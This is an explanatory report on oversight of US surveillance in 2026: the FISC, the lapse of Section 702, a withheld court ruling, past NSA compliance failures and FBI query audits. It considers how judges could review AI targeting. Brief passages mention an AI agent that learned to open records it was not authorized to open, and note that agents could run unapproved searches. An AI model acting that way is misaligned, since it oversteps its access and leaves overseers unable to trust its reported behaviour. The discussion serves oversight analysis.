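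The Church Committee's records became eligible for public release in October 2026, after a declassification review. The Senate committee told the CIA to give this review priority and supported its use of "appropriate AI tools" to speed it up. This could make records public years sooner. But AI would then help the CIA decide how much the public may read about the agency's past abuses, and the Senate committee did not ask for a check on what the software recommends withholding. Separately, the Senate committee's bill would require reports to the committees before agencies deploy novel uses of AI.

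### After the 2026 midterms

The Republican-run Congress gave the state of the intelligence agencies "little scrutiny" in 2025 and 2026, according to The Straits Times. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, by a contributor who helped write the 2004 law that reorganized US intelligence, was harsher and described Congress as "AWOL". He complained that Congress had let Section 702 expire in June, and that an acting director of national intelligence was running the agencies without a Senate hearing. The second complaint is out of date, since Jay Clayton held the post by August.

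Crawford would dispute the general charge. He told his committee in July that it could not be a "rubber stamp", and he pointed to records it had released on what he called false allegations about Trump and Russia, and on the 2017 shooting attack on members of Congress. But these examples concern earlier conduct, so they don't rebut the complaint that Congress neglected what the agencies were doing in 2025 and 2026.

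Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, will become chairman of the House intelligence committee in January 2027. He told Reuters on November 10 that he would investigate covert work overseas, the administration's dealings with contractors, and firings he considers retaliatory. In September he had written to a defense-industry group about "nakedly corrupt dealings with the private sector", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Top House Democrat Vows Probe of Intel Contractors* (2026).

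Himes also said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write about topics they think might be controversial. He had read a legally required survey showing that intelligence workers began to feel political pressure in 2025, and he was trying to have other internal reporting declassified. But his access has limits, and Reuters has reported that Gabbard's decision to revoke the security clearances of current and former officials damaged cooperation with Congress. The new majority's subpoenas may help repair that damage, but Himes has not explained how the investigations will proceed. He has not announced an inquiry into AI, although the inquiry into contractors could extend to the companies that supply it.

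## How do secret courts review automated surveillance?

In the United States, judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) decide whether to approve surveillance before it starts. When the government wants to wiretap one suspected spy, a judge examines the case against that person. Under Section 702, the program that collects foreigners' communications, a judge instead examines a set of rules, and the agencies then choose the targets. If AI systems come to make those choices, the judges will be approving a description of software they have probably never seen working.

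### How the court works

The chief justice of the United States chooses the FISC's eleven judges from the federal trial courts. They serve for up to seven years, keep their regular caseloads and take turns hearing applications, so a single judge normally decides each one.

Government lawyers usually begin by sending the court a draft application. The court's staff lawyers look for gaps in it and pass their doubts to the judge, who can ask for more facts, hold a hearing, or tell the government that the application will fail as it stands. The government then either files a final version, which may be narrower, or gives up. The process is *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears only from the government.

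In 2015 Congress created a panel of outside advisers with security clearances, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), so that the court would sometimes hear arguments from someone other than the government. A judge must appoint an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended a similar duty to the yearly review of Section 702. The advisers can be experts in technology as well as law, so a judge could appoint someone who understands machine learning. But they have no staff to investigate an agency, and they can't appeal if the judge rejects their argument.

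The government can appeal to a three-judge review court, whose members the chief justice also picks. A company that objects to an order to hand over data can appeal too. The people under surveillance normally can't, because they don't know about it, so most appeals come from the government, which wants more surveillance.

### One target or a set of rules

To tap one person's phone or email inside the United States, the government needs an individual order. The attorney general approves the application, and a federal officer swears to the facts suggesting that the target is a foreign power or its agent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must also describe the information sought, how long the surveillance will last, and how the agency will protect information about Americans. The judge must find probable cause,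 which means roughly that the evidence makes it fairly likely that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Under Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, agencies can monitor foreigners abroad without getting a court order for each target. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification with targeting rules for choosing whom to monitor, minimization rules that limit how agencies keep and share information about Americans, and querying rules for searching the collected data. The judge checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and either orders changes or approves the surveillance for up to a year. The government can then direct email and phone companies to hand over messages.

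Suppose an NSA analyst wants to read the emails of an arms dealer in Dubai. She records why she thinks he is a foreigner outside the United States and what she expects to learn, and her agency approves the choice without a judge seeing it. If the dealer writes to someone in Ohio, those emails are stored too, and an FBI agent can later search for the Ohioan's name without asking a judge.

Judges do not approve each target individually, partly because there are so many. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, so each of the eleven judges would have had to decide about 87 a day, every day of the year. There is also a legal argument, which even some critics accept. In the newsletter commentary *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step agrees that an Iranian officer has no Fourth Amendment rights for a judge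 to protect, and objects only to the searches for Americans.

### Is the court a rubber stamp?

Critics have long called the FISC a rubber stamp. According to Justice Department reports to Congress, it refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, replied in 2013 that these figures left out what happened before an application reached its final version. The court had tracked its work for three months and found that its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters. Later statistics support him. In 2017, according to the federal courts' annual report, the FISC received 1,614 applications, modified 391 orders, refused 50 in part and refused 26 entirely, so about 29 percent were not approved as submitted.

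That rate is respectable for a court that hears one side, but it measures only how often judges found fault with what the government showed them. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four orders for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found seventeen significant errors and omissions in the applications. According to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), the department conceded that two of the four orders were not valid. Locke Step draws the hopeful lesson that an investigator could count the errors because somebody had sworn to them on paper. But the inspector general could also read the FBI's files, while the judges who approved the orders had only the applications.

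The court has also ruled against the government on Section 702, finding that the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' messages violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, according to the Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019). Outside advisers had argued against the government. The government appealed, the review court upheld part of the ruling, and the FBI rewrote its procedures.

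The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the FISC for treating these questions quite unlike other federal courts (EFF 2023). It points to the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident whom the government charged with supporting a terrorist organization after agents read his emails. Because he was on trial, he had a lawyer to contest the search. In 2019 an appeals court held that searching the database is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A trial judge later ruled that the warrantless searches for his messages had violated the amendment, but she allowed the evidence. The FISC has continued to approve rules that allow such searches without a warrant.

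Calling these courts a rubber stamp is unfair to judges who send back a quarter of what they receive. Still, the Hasbajrami case suggests that it matters whether anyone argues against the government, although one case can't prove it.

### What would a judge need to know about an AI system?

No public record shows the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) ruling on an AI model that chooses targets or runs searches. Its rules of procedure give it a chance to review one, because the government must file a memorandum before using a new surveillance technique. The memorandum must explain the technique, how the government expects to use it, what legal issues it raises, and how the government will protect Americans' information.

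But government lawyers decide, at least at first, what counts as a new technique. They would probably include a model that picks which foreigners to monitor. They might see an assistant as office software if it only reorders messages the agency already holds, even if it largely determines whose messages anyone reads. The FISC's March 2026 ruling seems to have involved such a dispute, since the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals.

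If the NSA asked to use a model to select Section 702 targets, the judge would need to know how often it makes mistakes, measured on people whose nationality and location the agency had confirmed by other means. If the model were wrong about one in a hundred of the targets it judged to be foreigners abroad, a program the size of 2025's would put about 3,500 people under surveillance whom the law protects from it. The judge would also need the error rate of human analysts on the same cases, because the statute requires a reasonable belief that the target is a foreigner abroad, and analysts also make mistakes.

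If the agency says that an analyst approves every target, the judge should ask how long reviews take and how many of the model's suggestions analysts reject. The court's approval lasts up to a year, and developers may replace a model several times in that time. An order would therefore have to name the model version and specify which changes require the government to return to court.

AI agents would be harder to approve, because what they do depends on the tools and data they come across. A judge would want to see tests in which an agent could get a better result by breaking a rule, such as by running an unapproved search, and a full record of what the agent did.

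Nearly all of this information would come from the agency. Government lawyers must tell the court when they discover a misstatement or a violation, and an officer who lies under oath risks prosecution. These duties help prevent deception, but they work much less well when officials don't know about a problem. An officer could honestly swear to a description of an agent without knowing that, like the smuggling agent described earlier, it had learned to open records it was not authorized to open. The judge would then have approved a different system from the one in use. A technical adviser who could test the model directly might catch the difference, but the law does not clearly give advisers that access.

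Some AI surveillance might never come before the court. FBI Director Kash Patel told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data. Sen. Ron Wyden's office warns that no current law prevents the government from feeding the data it buys into AI systems.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three years, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for an American's messages. On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House's bill, shortly after Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow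 Fair Votes on Reforms* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, had reservations about Pulte and so voted against a three-year extension he had helped to draft. House Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte held the post. A three-week extension failed on June 11 by 198 votes to 218. According to Locke Step, nineteen Republicans voted against it, objecting that it lacked a warrant requirement.

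Collection continued because a transition clause keeps any order issued before the lapse in force until that order expires. The FISC had approved a one-year certification in March, so surveillance can continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies must still comply and that the court keeps its authority over the program. Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate.

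Unless Section 702 is renewed by March, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might bypass the FISC, leaving judges with less control over some surveillance than they had under Section 702.

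Supporters of renewing Section 702, including senior Democrats, wanted to act before the new Congress took over in January. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, the next chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waited. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would deny members a proper debate and vote.

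A warrant requirement would have judges decide on individual searches about Americans again, but it would not protect foreigners. It would also restrain AI agents, which could otherwise run thousands of searches about Americans without approval from anyone outside the agency.

Congress had not renewed the law as of December 4, 2026. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that by then some key lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades.

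### The ruling the government has not published

The court order that allows Section 702 surveillance to continue is secret. Federal law requires the director of national intelligence and the attorney general to review significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and publish either redacted versions or unclassified summaries. They had 180 days, until September 13, to do this for the ruling of March 17, 2026.

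Congress received the ruling in April. Wyden wanted it public before any vote on renewal and tried to write its release into a 45-day extension, but Cotton objected. On the Senate floor, Cotton accused Wyden of a habit of "distorting highly classified material in public" and warned of consequences (The Intercept, 2026). They settled on a letter in which Cotton and Warner, as leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for the ruling's release within 15 days (printed in Sen. Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). The letter was not binding, and May 15 passed without a release.

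The legal deadline passed too, although Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, had written in July that he expected to meet it. On October 26 Wyden and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, accused the administration of hiding the opinion to secure a renewal. They gave it until November 6 to release the opinion and name the officials responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

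The administration did not answer questions from Wired magazine, so its reasons are unknown. Delay is not unusual, since the ruling against the FBI's search procedures stayed secret for about a year. The Justice Department has also reportedly appealed the March ruling. But neither fact explains why officials could not publish even a summary.

The government did publicize more favorable claims. Eight days after the ruling, a fact sheet credited the FBI with 98.9 percent compliance on searches for Americans. Wired found that none of the seven government fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's criticism, according to IBTimes UK. Patel later told a hearing that FBI searches were over 99 percent compliant "per the FISA Court itself", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. Members of Congress could check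 such claims against the ruling, but their constituents could not. Thomas Massie, a Republican who read it in April, announced that he would vote against renewal, though the ruling may not have changed his vote.

Another secret besides the ruling may affect the vote. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) describes a separate classified matter, and Wyden said Americans "will be stunned" when they learn of it.

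On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the March opinion, after the office failed to respond to EPIC's October request. In an earlier suit of this kind, the court let the government withhold six significant FISC opinions in full and held that the plaintiffs could not use the publication law to get them through a freedom-of-information case.

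## What happened when the NSA's automated collection exceeded court limits?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2026 opinion is still secret, but the government has published many older ones, a large share of them after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2017 describe in detail how the NSA's automated systems went beyond what the court allowed, and how long it took the judges to find out. These systems followed fixed instructions, such as comparing two lists of phone numbers, and were not AI in the modern sense, so the NSA should have found them fairly easy to understand.

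### The phone-record alert list

In May 2006 the court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Every day, phone companies handed over records of which numbers had called each other. Nearly all the records belonged to people nobody was investigating, and Judge Reggie Walton later wrote that this alone would ordinarily have justified refusing the request. The court agreed because the NSA accepted that its analysts could search the records only with phone numbers they suspected of being linked to certain terrorist groups. They needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion," meaning one they could support with specific facts.

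The NSA already kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day, software compared the list with the newly arrived records and flagged any matches for analysts. They were allowed to examine a number's contacts only if the number had met the suspicion standard.

But the daily comparison was a search of the records, and most of the numbers on the list had never met the standard. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Walton wrote, the NSA had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers, or about 11 percent, by January 15, 2009. The software had used unapproved numbers every day since the program began.

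The NSA had told the court the opposite. In its first report, in August 2006, it stated that every foreign number on the list met the standard and that every domestic number either had the court's approval or had been in contact with a number that qualified. It gave a similar description in every later report until December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and nobody corrected it. The NSA explained that the lawyers and the operational staff had understood the same terms differently, and that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's design.

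The government reported the problem on January 15, 2009. Two weeks later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded to know which officials had known about it, and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators. In its *Memorandum of US* (2009), the U.S. government acknowledged that it had described the alert list inaccurately and had no authority to use it as it did. It said some staff had believed the rule covered only "archived" records, not those that had just come in. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. NSA lawyers had also approved the procedure partly because it resembled what the agency did with other intercepted data. Walton thought this pointed to a simpler cause, that the NSA had treated Americans' phone records like everything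 else it collected.

Further checks found more violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing that they were searching the phone records. The NSA retrained them and changed its search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the records, but two analysts later used another 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009, an internal review of the whole system found a second automated tool that had been searching with unapproved numbers since 2006.

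Walton concluded that the suspicion rule had "never functioned effectively", and that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with enough certainty whether the agency was obeying it. He also doubted that the program had achieved much. After nearly three years, the government's best evidence included three preliminary FBI investigations. He let the collection continue because officials insisted that it was vital, but he barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without the court's permission for each search, except to prevent an imminent threat to life.

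The government had argued that no further measures were necessary. According to its *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009), software installed on February 20 now blocked every unapproved number. Walton was unpersuaded because earlier fixes had failed. In another case before the court, the NSA had discovered that a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked since the agency activated the site about six months earlier. Walton ordered officials to swear that they had tested any new technical fix and shown that it worked.

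Homan and Kincaid (2014) report that the NSA's review also found that the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to some of the data, in breach of the rules. The NSA told the court about several more cases of mishandled data that September.

### Bundled internet messages

Two years later the court discovered that it had also misunderstood part of the NSA's collection under Section 702. The NSA got most Section 702 messages from internet companies, but about 9 percent came from "upstream" collection, which intercepts messages crossing the internet's main cables. The government's procedures had to be designed to prevent the NSA from intentionally collecting messages it knew were wholly domestic, with the sender and all recipients in the United States. The court had approved upstream collection believing that the NSA picked out individual messages. Some were to or from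 a target. The NSA also collected messages that only mentioned a target's email address or other identifier, a practice it called "about" collection.

The NSA's equipment collected "transactions", groups of data packets that travel together. A transaction can contain one email or several, and the equipment usually could not tell which. If a target's address appeared anywhere in a transaction, the equipment collected all of it, including messages that had nothing to do with the target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011, by Judge John Bates, records that the NSA had collected data this way since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008. The government first told the court about it in a letter on May 2, 2011.

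Bates sent the government written questions and warned officials that he might not be able to approve the collection. NSA staff then reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the more than 13.25 million transactions collected in the first half of 2011. About a tenth, 5,081, were bundles of several messages. Ten of these bundles contained a wholly domestic message, and the reviewers could not tell whether another 224 did. From these results, the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles with wholly domestic messages each year. Until then, the government had maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream collection.

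The reviewers had not checked transactions that contained only one message. When Bates asked about these, the NSA did not give him an estimate, but said that domestic messages should be no more common there than in bundles. There were about 12 million such transactions every six months, so Bates calculated that the same rate, about 0.2 percent, could mean as many as 46,000 more domestic messages a year. Adding these to the estimate for bundles gives the figure of 56,000 in The Japan Times' *NSA email collection violated law* (2013). The true number may well have been lower, because most of that total rests on an assumption about messages that nobody had examined.

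The sample of 50,440 transactions contained ten known cases, so a random sample of 500 would have had less than a one in ten chance of including even one.

The government argued that it had not collected the domestic messages intentionally, because it had filters to keep them out. Bates rejected this argument because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew what it collected. But the law required the NSA to avoid only messages that it knew were domestic at the moment of collection, and the equipment could not identify them then. Bates therefore found that the rules for choosing targets complied with the statute, although the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of it. The NSA had proposed to train analysts to recognize domestic messages and to display a warning banner, but Bates found that its rules for handling the messages after collection did not meet the requirements of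 either the statute or the Fourth Amendment.

He also wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. One was the phone-record case. Another involved the bulk collection of internet metadata (data about messages, not their contents), where almost every record included something the court had not authorized. The unauthorized collection had gone on since 2004, and the NSA did not notice it until it finished an internal review in August 2009.

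In November 2011 the NSA agreed to separate the riskiest bundles from its other data, let only specially trained analysts open them, and destroy any that contained wholly domestic messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the new rules, which also banned analysts from searching upstream data for Americans.

### Forbidden searches of upstream data

The NSA's search tools made the ban easy to break. Some searched many databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Judge Rosemary Collyer observed that analysts would have been more likely to follow the rule if they had been required to select upstream data.

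The NSA's inspector general found that analysts were breaking the ban, even though the inquiry covered only the first three months of 2015, certain systems, and searches for Americans who were themselves under surveillance. Early results from other internal reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they examined. The government blacked out the number of searches in the published opinion.

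Government lawyers told the court about the reviews on October 24, 2016, two days before Collyer's deadline for ruling on that year's certifications. They had not mentioned the reviews at a hearing on October 4, an omission Collyer blamed on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. She postponed her ruling twice, until April 2017. In March 2017, more than five years after agreeing to the ban, the NSA was still trying to list all the systems that stored upstream data and all the tools that could search it.

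Collyer described a separate problem, in which analysts using one search tool broke the general rules for looking up Americans in Section 702 data. The NSA estimated that 85 percent of a set of searches made between November 2015 and May 2016 had violated those rules. Analysts had been making such mistakes with the tool since about 2012, and the NSA could not reliably estimate how many. It also could not identify which intelligence reports had relied on the results, because its reports cite the messages they use, not the searches that found them.

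In March 2017 the NSA solved the upstream problem by ending "about" collection and undertaking to destroy the upstream internet data it already held. Collyer had objected that the NSA had not followed the safeguards that made "about" collection acceptable, but she had not ruled the practice itself illegal. Once the most worrying messages were gone, she agreed to lift the ban on searching upstream data for information about Americans, subject to the same approvals as for other Section 702 data.

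| Case | How long the breach lasted before the court knew its extent | Who found it | Did the judge find intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-record alert list | About two years and eight months, from May 2006 to January 2009 | Government officials, who reported it to the court | No. Walton doubted the NSA's explanation but did not find deliberate deception |
| Bundled internet messages | At least two years and eight months, from before September 2008 to May 2011 | The government disclosed the method, and an NSA sample made after the court's questions found the domestic messages | In part. Bates found that the NSA collected the bundles intentionally, but not that it set out to gather domestic messages |
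| Forbidden upstream searches | At least 21 months, from early 2015 to October 2016, and perhaps since the ban began in 2011 | The NSA's inspector general and compliance office | No. The NSA mainly blamed human error, and Collyer criticized its late disclosure |

### Did oversight work?

The case that oversight worked starts with the government reporting all of these breaches itself, although the reports embarrassed it. Walton then locked the NSA out of its own database, Bates refused to approve the rules until they changed, and the NSA gave up a collection method it had defended for years. Collyer approved the revised procedures because she thought the agencies and the Justice Department generally found and corrected problems in good time. The inspector general's results for early 2016 were also substantially better than the previous year's.

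Critics think this gives the NSA too much credit. emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's Lack of Candor Accusations* (2017), a blogger's commentary, argues that the agency had lost control of upstream searches by 2015 at the latest but continued them for two more years. Savage (2017), in *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case*, writes that the NSA never properly carried out the fix Bates accepted. Collyer's opinion gives some support for this, since the NSA had not trained any analysts to work with the separated bundles, although this may only mean that nobody opened them.

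The critics have the stronger case on detection. In April 2015 a software error made the NSA start collecting from accounts that only partly matched its targets. The agency took nine months to notice and one day to stop it, though cleaning up the data took longer. The larger cases were similar. Breaches went on for years while judges renewed their approval based on inaccurate descriptions, and the judges acted firmly within months of learning about them. Even Collyer complained that the government was too often late to report violations, in one case by eleven months.

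These opinions also cannot show how many breaches the NSA missed, because a court can describe only the ones that came to light. So although the government reported every breach in the opinions, that is weak evidence that it found most of them.

### What these cases can and cannot show about AI

The phone-record case shows the risk of using systems that nobody fully understands. Each part of the alert list was simple, but the NSA misdescribed the list to a court for more than two years because different people understood different parts. An AI model would add a part that even its developers can't fully explain. Its use would also be harder to check against the court's rule. Walton could compare 1,935 approved numbers with 17,835 in total because the NSA kept a list. A model that gave every phone number a suspicion score might leave no such list to count, and lawyers could argue about whether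 scoring a number was a search.

Bates's sample is more encouraging, because the reviewers did not need to understand the equipment. They compared what the NSA had collected with what the law allowed, and reviewers could check messages chosen by an AI model the same way. But the original reviewers could not classify 224 of the bundles, and Bates warned that internet services changed so often that nobody could predict exactly what the equipment would collect. Updates to an AI model would make prediction even harder.

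The 2017 case is the most relevant to AI agents. If an agent can use every database its operator can, it might search forbidden data thousands of times before anyone thinks to exclude it. Filters also depend on accurate labels. The NSA had wrongly labeled some upstream messages as coming from internet companies, so searches that were supposed to skip them probably did not, and an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would have made the same mistake.

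These cases cannot show what AI misalignment would look like in a secret agency. The NSA's software did what its programmers had told it to do, but their instructions did not match the court's rules. The opinions describe nothing like a system that learned to get around a restriction because doing so produced better results. The cases also cannot show whether AI would make breaches last longer. AI might shorten some of them, for example by reading the NSA's code to list every tool that could reach upstream data, which the agency's staff had not finished doing after five months.

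## Can query logs and automatic audits keep searches within the rules?

NSA analysts made improper searches for Americans for years, and the agency could not later identify which intelligence reports relied on the results. A query log helps prevent this. For each search of stored data, software records who searched, for what, why, and with whose approval, and auditors check the entries afterward. The FBI's log is the best documented, because the bureau's searches for Americans in Section 702 data caused a series of scandals. Logs and audits seem to have cut the FBI's violations sharply. But auditors can check only the searches that the software logs, and in 2025 the Justice Department told the FISC that an FBI tool had been running uncounted searches of raw data.

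### How the FBI logs a search

Suppose an FBI agent in Cleveland suspects that an engineer there is passing designs to a foreign government, and wants to know whether any foreigner under Section 702 surveillance has written to him. To run the search, she must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts indicating that she is likely to find it, and keep the search narrow. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes the steps that follow.

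The agent writes the facts on a form and sends it to an FBI lawyer. If the lawyer approves, the agent opens the search system, which leaves out Section 702 data unless she asks for it. She marks the engineer's email address as belonging to an American and enters her reasons, the lawyer's name and the date of approval. The system stores all of this with her identity and the search term.

Each week, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division start reviewing the previous week's searches for Americans. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing reviews the same searches. It checks, for example, that the term the agent typed matches the one a lawyer approved, and emails the agent if something is missing. The department must report every violation it finds to the FISC and to Congress. The department's lawyers check only a sample of the searches that agents label as not about an American.

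### The improper searches that led to these rules

The FBI adopted most of these controls after years of violations. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found growing numbers of improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an agent searched for a long list of names and gave one reason for all of them. In 2018 the FISC ruled against the FBI, partly because agents did not have to write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI began requiring a reason in 2019, but let agents pick one from a menu. In 2021 the court called it "questionable" whether choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts.

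By then agents had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. An April 2022 FISC opinion described many such cases, and press reports on it gave a total of about 278,000 improper searches.

Some agents did not know they were searching Section 702 data, because until 2021 the FBI's systems included it by default. Judge Collyer had criticized the same kind of design at the NSA. The FBI reversed the default, replaced the menu of reasons with a box for written ones, and required a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported 53 approved batch jobs in the autumn of 2022 and five in the autumn of 2024. The FBI's own auditors judged 82 percent of searches proper in a sample from 2020 and early 2021, and 96 percent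 in a later sample.

### What the 2024 law requires

In April 2024 Congress put most of these controls into law through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which also extended Section 702 for two years. Before searching for an American, FBI employees must write down the facts that justify the search and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it, unless somebody's life or safety is at risk. The FBI must log the search term, date, user and reasons. It must also train its searchers every year and punish repeated violations. With narrow exceptions, agents may no longer search Section 702 data solely to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

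RISAA also required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labels as being about an American within 180 days of the search. This requirement was set to end by April 20, 2026, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own audit process.

Searches for politicians, candidates and journalists need the approval of the FBI's deputy director. The law bars political appointees from approving them, which should make it harder for a president to have the FBI search for his critics. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. But the FBI told the inspector general that it had appointed him as a career official, so the ban did not apply to him. The inspector general found no violations of the ban. A log would preserve evidence of an abusive search even if a deputy director approved it, but it would not stop the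 search.

According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the FISC held in September 2024 that RISAA's new search rules apply only to data collected under certifications from 2024 onward. The FBI's court-approved procedures extend at least some of the protections to older data, but the executive branch could later ask the court to approve different procedures.

### The filter that was also a search

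In August 2024, four months after RISAA passed, Justice Department overseers learned about an FBI filtering tool that bypassed these rules, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described the tool in its opinion of March 18, 2025. An agent could choose a case file or a target's account from a menu, see a list of the people who had exchanged messages with the target, then pick one and read that person's communications.

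On screen, this looked like narrowing a set of results. The court ordered the government to find out whether it was really a new search. In February 2025 the Justice Department reported that it was, because each choice used the person's account as a search term and retrieved raw data.

Because the FBI had not counted these as searches, agents could look up Americans without giving a reason or getting approval, and nobody audited these lookups. The department could not say how many of the searches had been improper. It had no access to the historical data and was still asking the FBI what records existed.

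The same opinion describes a case in which better records let the FBI trace the effects of a mistake. A coding error had made the FBI keep about 72 million items, including emails and chats, longer than the rules allowed. The FBI could report that its staff had opened 130,514 items after the deletion date and had shared information from them 193 times.

The FBI turned off the filter and promised to notify the court if it brought the tool back. The court then approved the government's rules for another year. It observed that the FBI "seems to be improving", but the audits it based this on had not covered the filter.

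Later events are known only from second-hand accounts of the court's secret March 2026 ruling. According to The American Prospect (2026), which cites a New York Times report, the administration told Congress in talking points that the ruling required agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. The Brennan Center, citing the Times and The Washington Post, says the FBI had kept using a similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

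The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calls these "systemic violations". Outsiders can't check whether the court used language that strong. The department may have believed that the remaining tools only sorted results, but it had told the court a year earlier that one such tool did more than that, so it had good reason to examine the others.

### Two audits of the same log

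Department of Justice lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches from the year after RISAA passed that the FBI had labeled as being about Americans. They found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General. In 68 cases the search itself failed the legal test. Of these, 37 were typing errors, 13 were broader than necessary, usually because the agent forgot to apply an approved limit, and 18 were searches for which the agent lacked sufficient facts. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgments and did not review individual searches.

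These figures are averages. In 17 FBI field divisions, 0.9 percent of the searches that the lawyers checked failed the legal test, but in one division 11.6 percent did.

The FBI's defenders can point out that two offices, one of them outside the FBI, reviewed every logged search for an American. The inspector general worried that this duplicated work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency, reviewed the program in 2026 and concluded that the reforms had helped protect Americans' privacy so far, though it was too early to evaluate them fully.

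Critics reply that both offices were reading the same incomplete log. The FBI told Congress that it made 5,518 searches for Americans' data in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the real totals are unknown because the FBI failed to track all its searches. A second auditor may catch what the first overlooks, but neither can review a search that isn't in the log. The FBI's internal auditors also did not get the logs of a second, less-used search system until March 2025, almost a year after RISAA passed.

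The 98.9 percent figure that the government publicized after the March 2026 ruling has the same limitation. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) says the figure covers searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed.

An invented example shows how unlogged searches could hide most violations from an audit. Suppose the FBI logged 7,400 searches in a year and 98.9 percent followed the rules, which leaves about 81 violations. Suppose agents also made 10,000 searches with an unlogged tool, and 20 percent of those had no proper justification. That adds 2,000 violations and lowers overall compliance to about 88 percent. Auditors who checked only the logged searches would have found about 4 percent of the violations.

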